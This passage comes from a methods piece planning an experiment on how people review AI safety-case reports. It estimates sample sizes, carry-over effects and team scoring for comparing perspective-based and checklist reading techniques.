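The standard deviation of the difference between each reader's two scores is close to 20 points if the correlation between the scores, *r*, is 0.55, meaning that people who do well on one report also tend to do well on the other. If the two scores are unrelated, it rises to about 30. Chauvin and colleagues' results imply about 29, but they compared different people on the same manuscript and measured accuracy instead of detection, so their figure is probably too high for this design. At 29 points, a study with 40 readers could detect only a difference of about 13 points, and it would need about 80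 readers to detect a difference of 9. A pilot with ten people would give a rough idea of which figure is closer.

### Carry-over and team scores

Basili and colleagues warned that readers might keep using the first technique after they switch to the second. Balancing the order of the techniques doesn't solve this, because the effect can be stronger in one direction than in the other.

Suppose perspectives have a true advantage of 10 points over the checklist, and the 20 readers who start with perspectives keep half of it when they move to the checklist. Those readers will show a difference of only 5 points, and the other 20 will show 10. The average is 7.5, which the experiment could easily miss. The researchers would need about 1.8 times as many readers to have the same chance of detecting it as they would have of detecting the full 10 points.

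Researchers could test for carry-over from one technique to the next by comparing the total scores of people who used the techniques in different orders. But with 20 people in each order, the standard error of that comparison would be about 12 points, far too large to detect a carry-over of 5 points. It is safer to give each person only one technique, or to analyse only the first report each person read, although both options lose the benefit of comparing the same person's results under different techniques.

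Perspectives are supposed to help teams more than individuals, so the researchers would want to score teams. That also requires more people, because 40 people make only 13 teams of three. Combining the readers into every possible team, as the Osaka researchers did, produces many more scores from the same people.

| Design | Assumed standard deviation | Smallest difference with 40 people | People needed to detect 9 points |
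|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, both techniques | 20 points | 9 points | 40 |
| Individuals, both techniques | 29 points | 13 points | About 80 |
| Individuals, one technique each | 21 points | 19 points | About 170 |
| Teams of three, both techniques | 20 points | 16 points | About 120 |

The standard deviation is for differences between paired scores, except in the third row, where it is for the scores themselves. The team row assumes that differences between team scores vary as much as those between individual scores. Team differences might vary less, since one weak reader has less effect on a team, so fewer than 120 people might be enough.

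The reading time seems manageable even for the larger designs. If each reader spent half a day on each report, 40 readers would need 40 working days, about half the time the six reviewers of DeepMind's safety case spent on one document. Finding 120 or 170 qualified people may be harder. Researchers could fill some of the places with graduate students in machine learning, security and biology, but that would raise the same question about students and professionals that the software experiments left open.

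In a second version, the researchers could hide some defects, such as refusals that the testers counted as failures, in the test logs and transcripts instead of the report, and let readers request up to ten records. They would score both whether readers requested the right records and whether they noticed the defects in them.
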